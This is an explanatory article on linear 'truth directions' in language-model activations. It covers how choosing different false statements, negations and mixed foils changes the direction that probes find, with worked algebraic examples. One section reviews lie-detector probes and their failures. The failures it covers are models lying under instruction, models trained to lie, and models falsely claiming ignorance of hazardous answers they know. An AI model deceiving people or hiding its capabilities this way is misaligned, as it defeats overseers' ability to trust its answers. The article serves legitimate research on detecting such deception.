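# Whether truth directions in language models depend on the false statements used to find them

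## What a truth direction is and how the false examples help define it

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal numbers along which true statements score higher than false ones. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It can produce a falsehood even when it gets the same fact right elsewhere, and the text alone may give no sign of this. If the internal numbers represent truth in a consistent way, a simple calculation could flag the falsehood. To find the direction, researchers compare true examples with examples that are not true, and they have many choices for the second group. For example, a sentence could place Paris in any of nearly two hundred wrong countries, or it could fail to be true in many other ways.

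### Activations and probes

A language model given the statement "The city of Paris is in France." first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. This short sentence produces a few hundred activations, and anyone looking for a truth direction has to decide which one to read.

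Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to choose where in the model to look for a truth direction. They gave models of the LLaMA-2 family the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in a prompt that called for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the verdict moved towards TRUE. The activations that mattered were in three places. The first was the city's name, the second was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and the third was the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to give its verdict. Information about the whole sentence seems to collect in the second place, and for the 13-billion-parameter model they chose the full stop at layer 15.

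A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, here true or false. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, the dot product θ · *x*. The list of weights θ is as long as the activation, so it is a direction in the same space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. The method takes little compute. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needs one dot product per response and no extra run of the model.

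Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A score of 0 means that the probe ranks every false example above every true one, so it still separates the two groups perfectly, but with the sign reversed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements scored close to 0 on the negated versions at some early layers.

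### Two ways to compute the direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Logistic regression starts from the errors instead. It converts each score into a probability that the statement is true, using a function σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then looks for the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. With *y* = 1 for a true statement and *y* = 0 for a false one, the weights are

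$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta \cdot x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(\theta \cdot x_i)) \,\big]$$

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth has one direction and an unrelated feature has another, not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression misses the truth direction because it tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature to separate the training examples more cleanly. The difference of means recovers the truth direction if the unrelated feature has the same average in the true and false statements. In Marks and Tegmark's tests on the two larger LLaMA-2 models, both methods classified statements about equally well.

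Both methods also depend on the false examples. The false average is one of the two terms in the difference of means, so a set of false statements with a different average gives a different vector. In logistic regression, the false examples enter the loss through the terms with *y* = 0.

### How Marks and Tegmark made their false statements

Most later work on truth directions uses or adapts the datasets that Marks and Tegmark built in 2023. They wanted each dataset to cover one topic and use one template, with statements so simple that the models would almost certainly handle them correctly.

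| Dataset | Form of the statement | What makes an item false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." | A wrong country |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." | A wrong English word |
| Number comparisons | "x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y" | The numbers are in the wrong order |
| Negated cities and translations | The same sentences with "not" | The country or translation is right |
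| Compound with "and" | "It is the case both that … and that …" | At least one part is false |
| Compound with "or" | "It is the case either that … or that …" | Both parts are false |

Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false sentence about each, such as the false "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that the country name alone would not suggest whether a sentence was true. For the translations, they paired half of the Spanish words with their correct meanings and the other half with random English words from the same list, such as "silla" with "neighbor". The number sets contain all 1,980 ordered pairs of the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten, and half of these pairs are false without any swapping.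 For the compound sets, they adjusted the probability of each part being true so that the whole sentence was true half of the time.

The wrong country in each false sentence could instead have been a neighbour of the right one, a country where many people wrongly place the city, or one that does not exist. Each choice changes what else, besides falsehood, distinguishes the false sentences from the true ones.

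Wording is the easiest such difference to check. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and letter sequences of the statements, without any language model. On the city statements they reached 46% accuracy, no better than guessing, so the careful choice of countries had kept wording from predicting truth. On the "larger than" statements they reached 99%, probably because a sentence beginning "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, whatever follows. High accuracy on that set alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth. But wording cannot explain all of the probes' accuracy. When Garg trained the word-based classifier on both number sets and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes on activations scored 97% with the same training and test sets.

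Likelihood is harder to remove, because putting a random wrong country in a sentence makes it both false and something hardly anyone would write. Across the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave the text. Across the translations, the correlation was 0.95. In the negated sets the correlations were negative, at −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false. To test whether a direction for likely text would work as well as a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark also built a comparison set of 10,000 passages with no factual claim to judge, each ending in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token.

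They define truth narrowly, as whether a factual statement is correct, which leaves out correct answers to questions, deception, and obedience to an instruction. They also concede that such uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Hardly anybody believes false sentences such as "Baghdad is in China", so the direction from true to false is also a direction from believed to not believed.

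### Foils in the philosophy of explanation

Philosophers of explanation use the term "foil" for what a fact is contrasted with. For truth directions, the foil is the set of not-true examples whose activations are subtracted from those of the true examples.

The idea comes from the study of why-questions. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, Van Fraassen (1980) pointed out that someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it when he could have handed it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the last of these. Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question has the form "Why P rather than the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives that the context usually supplies. Some choices of X leave the question without an answer. If a mother asks why her eldest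 son, alone among her sons, has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the conversation had been about his country club, where every member has a history of untreated syphilis, the same question would mean why he fell ill when the other members did not, and his syphilis would not explain that.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton applied the idea to causes. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has one when other countries with a drought do not. That may be because India's government failed to stock food. Lipton proposed that to explain why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), we must find a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, Johnson taking steroids would explain why he beat Christie only if Christie took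 none. Lipton noted that this is close to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that match in everything except one possible cause.

A direction computed as true minus false works in much the same way. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share on average and leaves the differences. Because each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, any part of the activation that depends on the city alone cancels exactly. In the translation set, each Spanish word appears only once, so the contribution of the particular words cancels only roughly. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, distinguishes comparing a case with the other ways it could have gone from comparing it with a different case, a distinction that the phrase "rather than" tends to blur. The city pairs are close to the first kind of comparison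 and the translations to the second.

Gijsbers also discusses an example of Lipton's that applies to truth directions. A preference for contemporary plays can explain why someone saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why they went to the theatre at all, because the contrast assumes that they went. Similarly, every sentence in the cities set is about a real city and a real country, so a direction found from that set is not guaranteed to work on sentences that aren't. Lipton left open how to handle cases that differ in several respects, as real cases usually do. This matters here because the true and false city sentences differ in truth, in likelihood, and in how closely the city and the country are associated.

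The parallel with explanation has a limit. For van Fraassen, what counts as an answer depends partly on the asker's interests. A truth direction is a measurement, so once researchers have fixed the examples, layer, token and method, the resulting vector doesn't depend on what they meant to ask. They get a vector even when the two groups of examples differ only by chance, whereas van Fraassen could say in such a case that the question has no answer. Two quite different sets of false examples might also give nearly the same direction, if the model has a single strong feature for truth that outweighs everything else. The parallel gives a reason to think the choice of false examples might matter, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in a given model.

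### The kinds of foil

Researchers have varied the foil in at least seven ways.

- Negated: "The city of Paris is not in France" is false although it joins the right city to the right country.
- Compound: a sentence with "and" can be false because of one part while the other part is true.
- Likely: the falsehood is text to which the model gives a high probability, as it does when earlier examples in the prompt were all answered wrongly.
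- Believed: the falsehood is one that many people hold. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat human misconceptions, count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false because it holds only within astrology.
- Invented: "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago" concerns places that do not exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) generates such names by recombining short letter sequences from real ones, and labels the statements neither true nor false.
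- Fictional: the names come from well-known stories, so the model has probably met them in training. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels these statements "neither" as well, even when they are correct within the story.
- Instructed: the prompt tells the model to lie. Here the foil may differ from the true examples in the instruction as well as in the answer, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the two separate labels, one for a deceptive instruction in the prompt and one for a false answer.

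Some methods do without true and false labels altogether and search for a direction in pairs of opposite answers.

### Why a lie detector depends on the foil

The choice of false examples matters because people want to use truth directions on other kinds of falsehood too. One of the main hopes for these probes is lie detection, where the interesting lies are the ones nobody wrote down beforehand. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and noted that they differed most in their training data. One was trained on the city and translation statements, both plain and negated. On Llama 3.3 70B, it scored an AUROC of 0.982 on a test where the false answer was the likelier one, but 0.070 on a test where the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. For example, if the prompt asked for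 square brackets, the choices for 7 + 6 were a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]". The probe's training statements came with no instructions, so its false examples gave it no way to distinguish being false from following an instruction.

Probes also fail on some of the lies in a benchmark by Al Zami and colleagues, which four open models produced. In the hardest part, a model responds that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier testing showed that it could answer. The benchmark's own probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, scored 0.12 on this part for Llama, far below guessing. A similar probe at a middle layer ranked these lies well, but it caught none of them at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of ordinary answers.

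Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that lie detectors can do substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models of similar size that lie because a prompt tells them to. They add that lying could arise at any stage of a deployed model's training, and might look different inside the model depending on the stage.

One response is to train the probe on more kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on every available kind did well on all the datasets, while one trained only on a kind of lying that inverts what the listener expects scored about 0.28 on the other kinds. This result supports using varied training data, but it doesn't show that a probe would work on lies unlike any in the collection. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes the same approach much further, with 163,016 transcripts drawn from deception games, from instructions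 and pressure to lie, and from conversations in which the assistant has already behaved badly. These groups also include text that the model did not write, so that a probe cannot use authorship as a stand-in for lying.

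## What changing the false examples does to the direction

Swapping one kind of false example for another, or mixing several kinds, changes the average of the false examples. With the difference-of-means method, researchers can use simple algebra to calculate exactly how this changes the direction. Other methods also depend on how widely the examples spread around their average, so the same swap can turn their directions by a different amount.

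### The old direction plus the gap between the foils

Let μ_T be the average activation of the true statements. Let F be a foil of ordinary false statements, such as cities placed in random wrong countries, with average μ_F, and let G be its replacement, with average μ_G. The old direction is θ_F = μ_T − μ_F and the new one is θ_G = μ_T − μ_G. Adding and subtracting μ_F gives

$$\theta_G = (\mu_T - \mu_F) + (\mu_F - \mu_G)$$

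The first bracket is the old direction. The second is the difference between the averages of the two sets of false statements, which doesn't depend on the true statements. If those averages are the same, the direction doesn't change, however different the sentences look. If they differ because of something unrelated to truth, such as how familiar the names are, the new direction includes all of that difference.

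The same choice arises for other concepts. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that "This film is wonderful" can be contrasted with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours". The first contrast gives a direction from a bad opinion to a good one, and the second gives a direction from no opinion to a good one. For truth, false statements correspond to the sentence about the awful film, and statements that are neither true nor false correspond to the one about its running time. The team compared the two kinds of direction for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. They scaled the directions to the same length, added them to activations from five models, and measured the effect with a separate classifier that distinguishes the opposite poles. On average, the direction found against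 opposites raised the classifier's standardised score by 0.294, and the one found against neutral text raised it by 0.055, less than a fifth as much.

A mixed foil gives a mixture of directions. If a share *w* of the foil comes from F and the rest from G, then

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = w\,\theta_F + (1-w)\,\theta_G$$

The direction depends on the proportions of each kind of statement as well as on which kinds are included. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the difference of means to three labels (true, false and neither) by contrasting each label with the other two together, so the direction for "true" comes from comparing true statements with a mix of the other two kinds. This method generally gave weaker and less consistent estimated effects. The paper connects this to an earlier finding that the method can become unstable when statements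 labelled "neither" are added, because changing the mix of statements in a group shifts its average.

### An example with three axes

Three made-up axes are enough to show how changing the false examples affects the direction, although real activations have thousands of dimensions. One axis stands for truth, one for how strongly the model associates the city with the country, and one for how familiar the names are.

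| Group | Example | Truth | Association | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | "The city of Paris is in France." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary false | "The city of Baghdad is in China." | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Invented | "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With ordinary false statements as the foil, the direction is (2, 2, 0). It gives truth and association equal weight, because the two always go together in these examples, and it ignores familiarity, because all the names are real. With invented names as the foil, the direction is (1, 2, 2). It now gives familiarity twice the weight of truth. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

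$$\frac{2\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 2}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{9}} = 0.71$$

which is an angle of 45 degrees. A foil with half of each kind gives (1.5, 2, 1), about 23 degrees from the old direction.

The new direction still ranks true statements above ordinary false ones, even though its calculation included no ordinary false statements. True statements score 5, ordinary false ones −1 and invented ones −4. The coordinates are only an illustration and don't show how far invented names would rotate the direction in a real model.

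### When the old ranking holds

The new direction ranks the average true statement above the average ordinary false one if the difference between their scores is positive. That difference is

$$\theta_G\cdot\mu_T - \theta_G\cdot\mu_F = \theta_G\cdot\theta_F$$

The averages keep their old ranking whenever the dot product of the two directions is positive, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Even an 80-degree rotation does not reverse the ranking, but rotation does bring the averages closer together. When both directions have length 1, a 45-degree rotation multiplies the distance between the true and ordinary false averages by the cosine of 45 degrees, reducing it from 2.83 to 2.00.

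The dot product turns negative only if the average of the new foil scores higher on the old direction than the true statements do. This could happen with false sentences whose parts the model associates very strongly, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia." Suppose such a foil is at (−1, 4, 1). The old direction scores it at 6 and the true statements at 4. The new direction is (2, −3, 0), at 101 degrees to the old one. It scores ordinary false statements at 1 and true ones at −1, because its negative weight on association outweighs its positive weight on truth.

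Mixing different kinds of false statements can fix this. A foil with 60% ordinary false statements and 40% strongly associated ones gives (2, 0, 0), a direction for truth alone. Marks and Tegmark use similar reasoning when they train on pairs of datasets in which an unrelated feature accompanies truth in one and falsehood in the other. But in the example, the unwanted features cancel exactly only at 60 to 40, and in a real model, nobody knows in advance which proportions would cancel which features.

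### The retraining test and the transfer test

Researchers can test the effect of a new foil in two ways. In a retraining test, they fit a new direction with the new foil and compare it with the old one. In a transfer test, they keep the old direction and see whether it separates true statements from the new foil. For the difference of means, the dot product θ_F · θ_G determines both results, at least for the averages, because the gap between the true statements and foil G on the old direction is θ_F · (μ_T − μ_G), which equals θ_F · θ_G. The two tests can give different results when individual statements vary around their averages, or when the probe has to classify statements as true or false and not just rank them.

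*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* describes a slightly different retraining test. Its baseline probe contrasts true statements with everything else. The researchers then relabel as true one group of statements that are neither true nor false, refit the probe with the layer and other settings fixed, and count how many held-out true statements the probe no longer classifies as true. Relabelling moves statements from the comparison group to the true group, so the averages of both groups change. As a control, the researchers relabel random vectors that match the statistics of real activations, which indicates how much disruption comes from adding any extra material to the true group.

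Counting correct true-or-false verdicts is a stricter test than checking whether true statements score higher than false ones, because a verdict also depends on a threshold. In the three-axis example, the threshold halfway between the two training averages is 0 for the old direction and 0.5 for the new one. A true statement that scores 0.3 on the new direction is therefore classified as false, even if every false statement scores lower.

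In the transfer test, a high AUROC for separating true statements from invented ones does not show that the probe can recognise statements without a truth value. On the old direction, the invented statements score −2, between the true ones at 4 and the ordinary false ones at −4. The AUROC is high because the true statements score above the invented ones, but a probe that labels every statement true or false using a threshold of 0 would label the invented ones false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that existing probes often label statements that are neither true nor false as one or the other with high confidence.

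Retraining tests also need a baseline for chance, since two random samples of the same foil give slightly different directions. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) derives how different. If the positive examples stay fixed and the foil is a random sample of *N* examples, the total variance of the difference of means is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

where tr(Σ) is the foil's variance added up over all dimensions. Four times as many examples halve the typical error. In a large space the error can be serious. For instance, suppose that the foil had a variance of 1 in each of 5,000 dimensions and that the real gap between the averages had a length of 3. Two foils of 100 examples from the same source would then give directions with a cosine of only about 0.15, and it would take foils of 10,000 to bring the cosine up to 0.95. A low cosine between directions from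 two different foils means little until someone has compared it with the cosine between two halves of the same foil.

### Four senses in which a direction can survive

A claim that a truth direction "survives" a new foil could mean that the angle stays the same, that the new direction still ranks the old examples correctly, that the old direction works on the new foil, or that both directions have the same effect when added to the model's activations. To put numbers on the two senses that concern ranking, we need the spread of the examples as well as their averages. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a standard formula for this. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, a direction *w* has

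$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,w}}\right)$$

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ_within is the average of their covariance matrices, which describe how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The numerator is the gap between the groups along *w*, and the denominator grows with their spread along *w*. A positive dot product between *w* and δ guarantees only an AUROC above 0.5.

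With a variance of 1 on every axis, the swap from ordinary false to invented statements comes out as follows.

| Sense | What to measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same angle | Cosine between the old and new directions | 0.71 |
| Same ranking on the old contrast | AUROC of the new direction on true against ordinary false | 0.92 (old direction: 0.98) |
| Success on the new foil | AUROC of the old direction on true against invented | 0.93 (new direction: 0.98) |
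| Same steering effect | Where each direction moves an average ordinary false statement | Old: (1, 1, 1). New: (0, 1, 3) |

By the first measure the direction has changed a great deal, while by the next two it has lost only a few points.

The last row concerns steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the difference of means is the single shift that minimizes the average squared distance between negative examples and their positive partners. The proof applies to the negative examples used to compute that difference. In the three-axis example, the old direction moves an ordinary false statement exactly to the average true one. The new direction moves it only halfway along the truth axis and far beyond any real names in familiarity. The model's output then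 depends on which of these axes its later layers use.

A direction that classifies statements well can still steer the model poorly, even when the false examples stay the same. In one of Marks and Tegmark's experiments on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the difference-of-means direction from the city statements moved the model's verdict on false translations 77% of the way towards its verdict on true ones. The logistic regression direction from the same statements moved it only 13% of the way, though the two directions classified the translations about equally well.

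### Why other methods turn by a different amount

Marks and Tegmark also use a corrected version of the difference of means when they classify new statements from the dataset they trained on:

$$\theta = \Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(\mu_T - \mu_F)$$

This correction is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method. When the axes vary independently, it divides the weight on each axis by that axis's variance, so features that vary a lot within the groups count for less. Changing the false examples changes Σ_within as well as the average. Suppose some invented names look almost real and others don't, so the average variance of familiarity within the groups is 5, while the other axes still have a variance of 1. The corrected direction is then (1, 2, 0.4), only 21 degrees from the old one. If familiarity hardly varies within either group and its variance is 0.25, the corrected direction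 is (1, 2, 8), which is 75 degrees from the old one. The plain difference of means turns by 45 degrees in both cases.

A mixed foil brings in extra spread, because its examples cluster around two averages. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues write out the covariance of two pooled groups, which for a mixed foil is

$$\Sigma_{\text{mix}} = w\,\Sigma_F + (1-w)\,\Sigma_G + w(1-w)\,(\mu_F-\mu_G)(\mu_F-\mu_G)^{\top}$$

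The last term is the variance due to the gap between the two foils. The correction reduces the weight along that gap, which brings the foils' scores closer together. In the three-axis example, if the spread within each kind of statement is very small, the corrected direction approaches (1.6, 2, 0.8). It scores both ordinary false and invented statements at −2.8, whatever the mixture of the two. The plain difference of means, by contrast, moves from (2, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 2) as the share of invented statements grows.

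Logistic regression has no explicit correction, but it also depends on more than the averages. Im and Li show that its first training step from zero weights is close to the difference of means. The probe initially gives every example a probability of one half, so every example counts equally in that step. As training continues, the examples the probe already gets right count less, and the difficult ones have more influence. If some direction separates the training examples perfectly, the weights tend towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Adding a thousand very easy falsehoods to a foil could therefore shift the difference of means a long way but barely change the direction logistic regression finds.

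Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, logistic regression and the corrected difference of means give the same direction if the true and false groups are both normally distributed with the same covariance. Changing the false statements can easily break that condition. Invented names, for example, may vary in ways that real ones do not, and then the two methods' directions are not guaranteed to change in the same way.

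Classifiers for concepts other than truth also tend to tilt away from unrelated features. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) demonstrates this with a small linear example, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested it on directions for concepts in image networks. In a two-dimensional simulation, they kept the concept on the horizontal axis and rotated only the noise. The classifier's direction turned away from the axis, while the difference of means stayed on it. They then inserted artificial concepts into real images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image's activations with and without the concept to measure the change it caused. The difference of means was closer to that change than the classifier's direction was in every layer tested, although the classifier separated the two groups of images better.

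If changing the false statements rotates a logistic regression direction, the cause may be a change in their average activation or only a change in the noise. Repeating the comparison with the difference of means can help tell which. The difference of means isn't a pure measure of truth, though, because invented names differ from real ones on average, and it includes all of that difference.

### Comparing directions where the data vary

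Plain cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, although activations barely vary along most of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, each activation has 8,192 numbers, but the data effectively occupy fewer than 200 dimensions. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores. The training examples also hardly constrain those weights, so two probes can differ there by chance. Most pairs of probes in that study had cosines near zero, including the probes for definitions and for empirical facts, even though the definitions probe separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99.

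Mahalanobis cosine similarity deals with this by weighting the comparison with the covariance Σ of the test data, true and false statements together:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and the terms in the denominator are the standard deviations of those scores, so the formula is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. The name comes from Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse, Σ⁻¹. Ying and colleagues explain that Mahalanobis distance compares data points, whereas this formula compares weight vectors that act on data, so it needs Σ instead. With Σ⁻¹, the dimensions that vary least would count the most.

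The table uses the three-axis example to show how much this can matter. It compares the directions (2, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 2) on true and ordinary false statements. Within each group, the variance is 1 on the truth and association axes, and the table covers three different variances on the familiarity axis.

| Variance of familiarity | Plain cosine | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC of the new direction |
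|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

If all the cities are about equally well known, the extra weight on familiarity does almost no harm. If they range from Paris to places that rarely appear in the model's training data, the same weight adds so much noise that the new direction separates true statements from false ones poorly. The plain cosine is the same in all three cases.

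On real models, too, the Mahalanobis version tracks transfer between datasets much more closely than the plain cosine does. Fitting the second direction requires labelled examples from the new contrast, and the measure's value depends on which statements supply the covariance, so a comparison between foils has to specify them. Ying and colleagues found a weaker relation with transfer when the reference direction was a difference of means, a common choice in work on truth directions. The measure applies only to reading scores from activations. In steering, researchers add the whole vector to the activations, including the parts along dimensions where ordinary text barely varies, and those parts may still affect what the model does next.

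## Negated and compound statements

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but changes little else. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, yet it names the same city and country as the true statement. A direction that tracks truth should score it low, while one that tracks how well the city and country match should score it high. Compound statements allow a different check, because "Paris is in France and Baghdad is in China" is false as a whole even though its first part is true.

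### Probes that got negations backwards

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested one of the first lie detectors for language models on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell had built it by training small neural networks on activations from six sets of mostly affirmative statements, about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters and added a seventh set about capitals. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained one group of probes only on affirmative statements about other topics, and a second group on all the affirmative statements plus the negations from the other negated topic.

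| Test set | Training statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 56% | 46% | 43% |
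| Negated companies | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated facts | 57% | 63% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy. Five of the six results from affirmative training alone were below that. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in others. Their first candidate is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would label every negated statement false and get about half of them right, so it can't account for an accuracy of 37%. To score that far below chance, a probe has to rely on something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

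The results after adding negations are weaker evidence than they appear. For the test on facts, the training data included 550 negated company statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of the examples could train the probe not to rely on a feature that worked on the rest. Even so, accuracy in the two earlier layers rose by about 20 percentage points.

### A feature that changes sides

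Marks and Tegmark proposed a feature of this kind, which they call "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. It correlates with truth in the city statements and with falsehood in their negations. So does the probability of the text, although probes they trained on likely and unlikely text were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones overall.

The three-axis example needs only two more rows to show what such a feature does.

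| Group | Example | Truth | Association | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | "The city of Paris is in France." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False | "The city of Baghdad is in China." | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| True negated | "The city of Baghdad is not in China." | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| False negated | "The city of Paris is not in France." | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The affirmative statements give the direction (2, 2, 0), and the negated ones give the perpendicular direction (2, −2, 0). True and false negated statements both score 0 on the affirmative direction, so the probe cannot separate them.

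Now suppose that the model represents association twice as strongly, so that every number in that column doubles. The affirmative direction becomes (2, 4, 0). It still separates affirmative statements perfectly, with scores of 10 and −10, but it scores true negated statements at −6 and false ones at 6. The probe is always right on one kind of sentence and always wrong on the other. If *a* is the strength of the association axis relative to truth, the cosine similarity between the affirmative direction θ_A and the negated direction θ_N is

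$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_N)=\frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}$$

This is 0 when the two features are equally strong, −0.6 when association is twice as strong as truth, and positive only when association is weaker.

Pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem in the example. The true statements then average (1, 0, 1) and the false ones (−1, 0, 1), so their difference is (2, 0, 0), a direction for truth alone. But with association doubled and 70% of the statements affirmative, the pooled direction is (2, 1.6, 0), which still scores false negated statements above true ones. To correct this, the affirmative share must fall below 62.5%. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were neural networks, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them exactly, but 3% negations would hardly have changed a difference of means.

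A simpler design uses "not" only in the false statements, contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in France". This also cancels association, since both sentences name the right country, but it lets the probe succeed by detecting the word "not". In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of several languages, probes at middle layers identified whether a sentence was negated with perfect accuracy. Partly for this reason, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, builds false examples without "not", turning "The Sun is a star" into "The Sun is a planet". Another reason is that an extra word shifts the position of every later token, so the subtraction cancels less of what the two sentences share. Studies that do use negation therefore usually negate both true and false statements.

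When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on negated as well as affirmative statements about cities, the probes became more accurate on other datasets, with most of the gain on negated translations. They also saw a gain from number comparisons, none of which contain "not". In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the "larger than" statements separate into true and false along one direction and the "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separate along the same direction. The smallest, 7-billion-parameter model groups these sentences by surface features such as the word "eighty".

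The feature whose link to truth reverses here may well be whether the first number is larger than the second, which makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false. If so, the trouble with negation is one case of a more general problem. A direction found from one form of sentence can include any feature associated with truth in that form, and that association may reverse in another form.

### One general direction and one that depends on polarity

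Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), described this pattern with two directions. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. In their account, the activation for statement *j* in dataset *i* is roughly

$$x_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

Here μ_i is the dataset's average activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points towards truth for both affirmative and negated statements, while the contribution of t_P changes sign when the statements are negated. The true average minus the false average is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Adding these differences gives 4t_G, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4t_P. In the three-axis example, t_G is the truth axis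 and t_P is the association axis.

The product τ*p* is 1 for true affirmative statements and false negated statements, which are the statements that would be true with any "not" removed. So t_P follows the truth of the claim before negation. In the city data, that claim is true exactly when the sentence names the right country. The formula therefore fits equally well whether t_P carries an early judgement of the claim or only the association between the city and country names, because the labels are identical in both cases.

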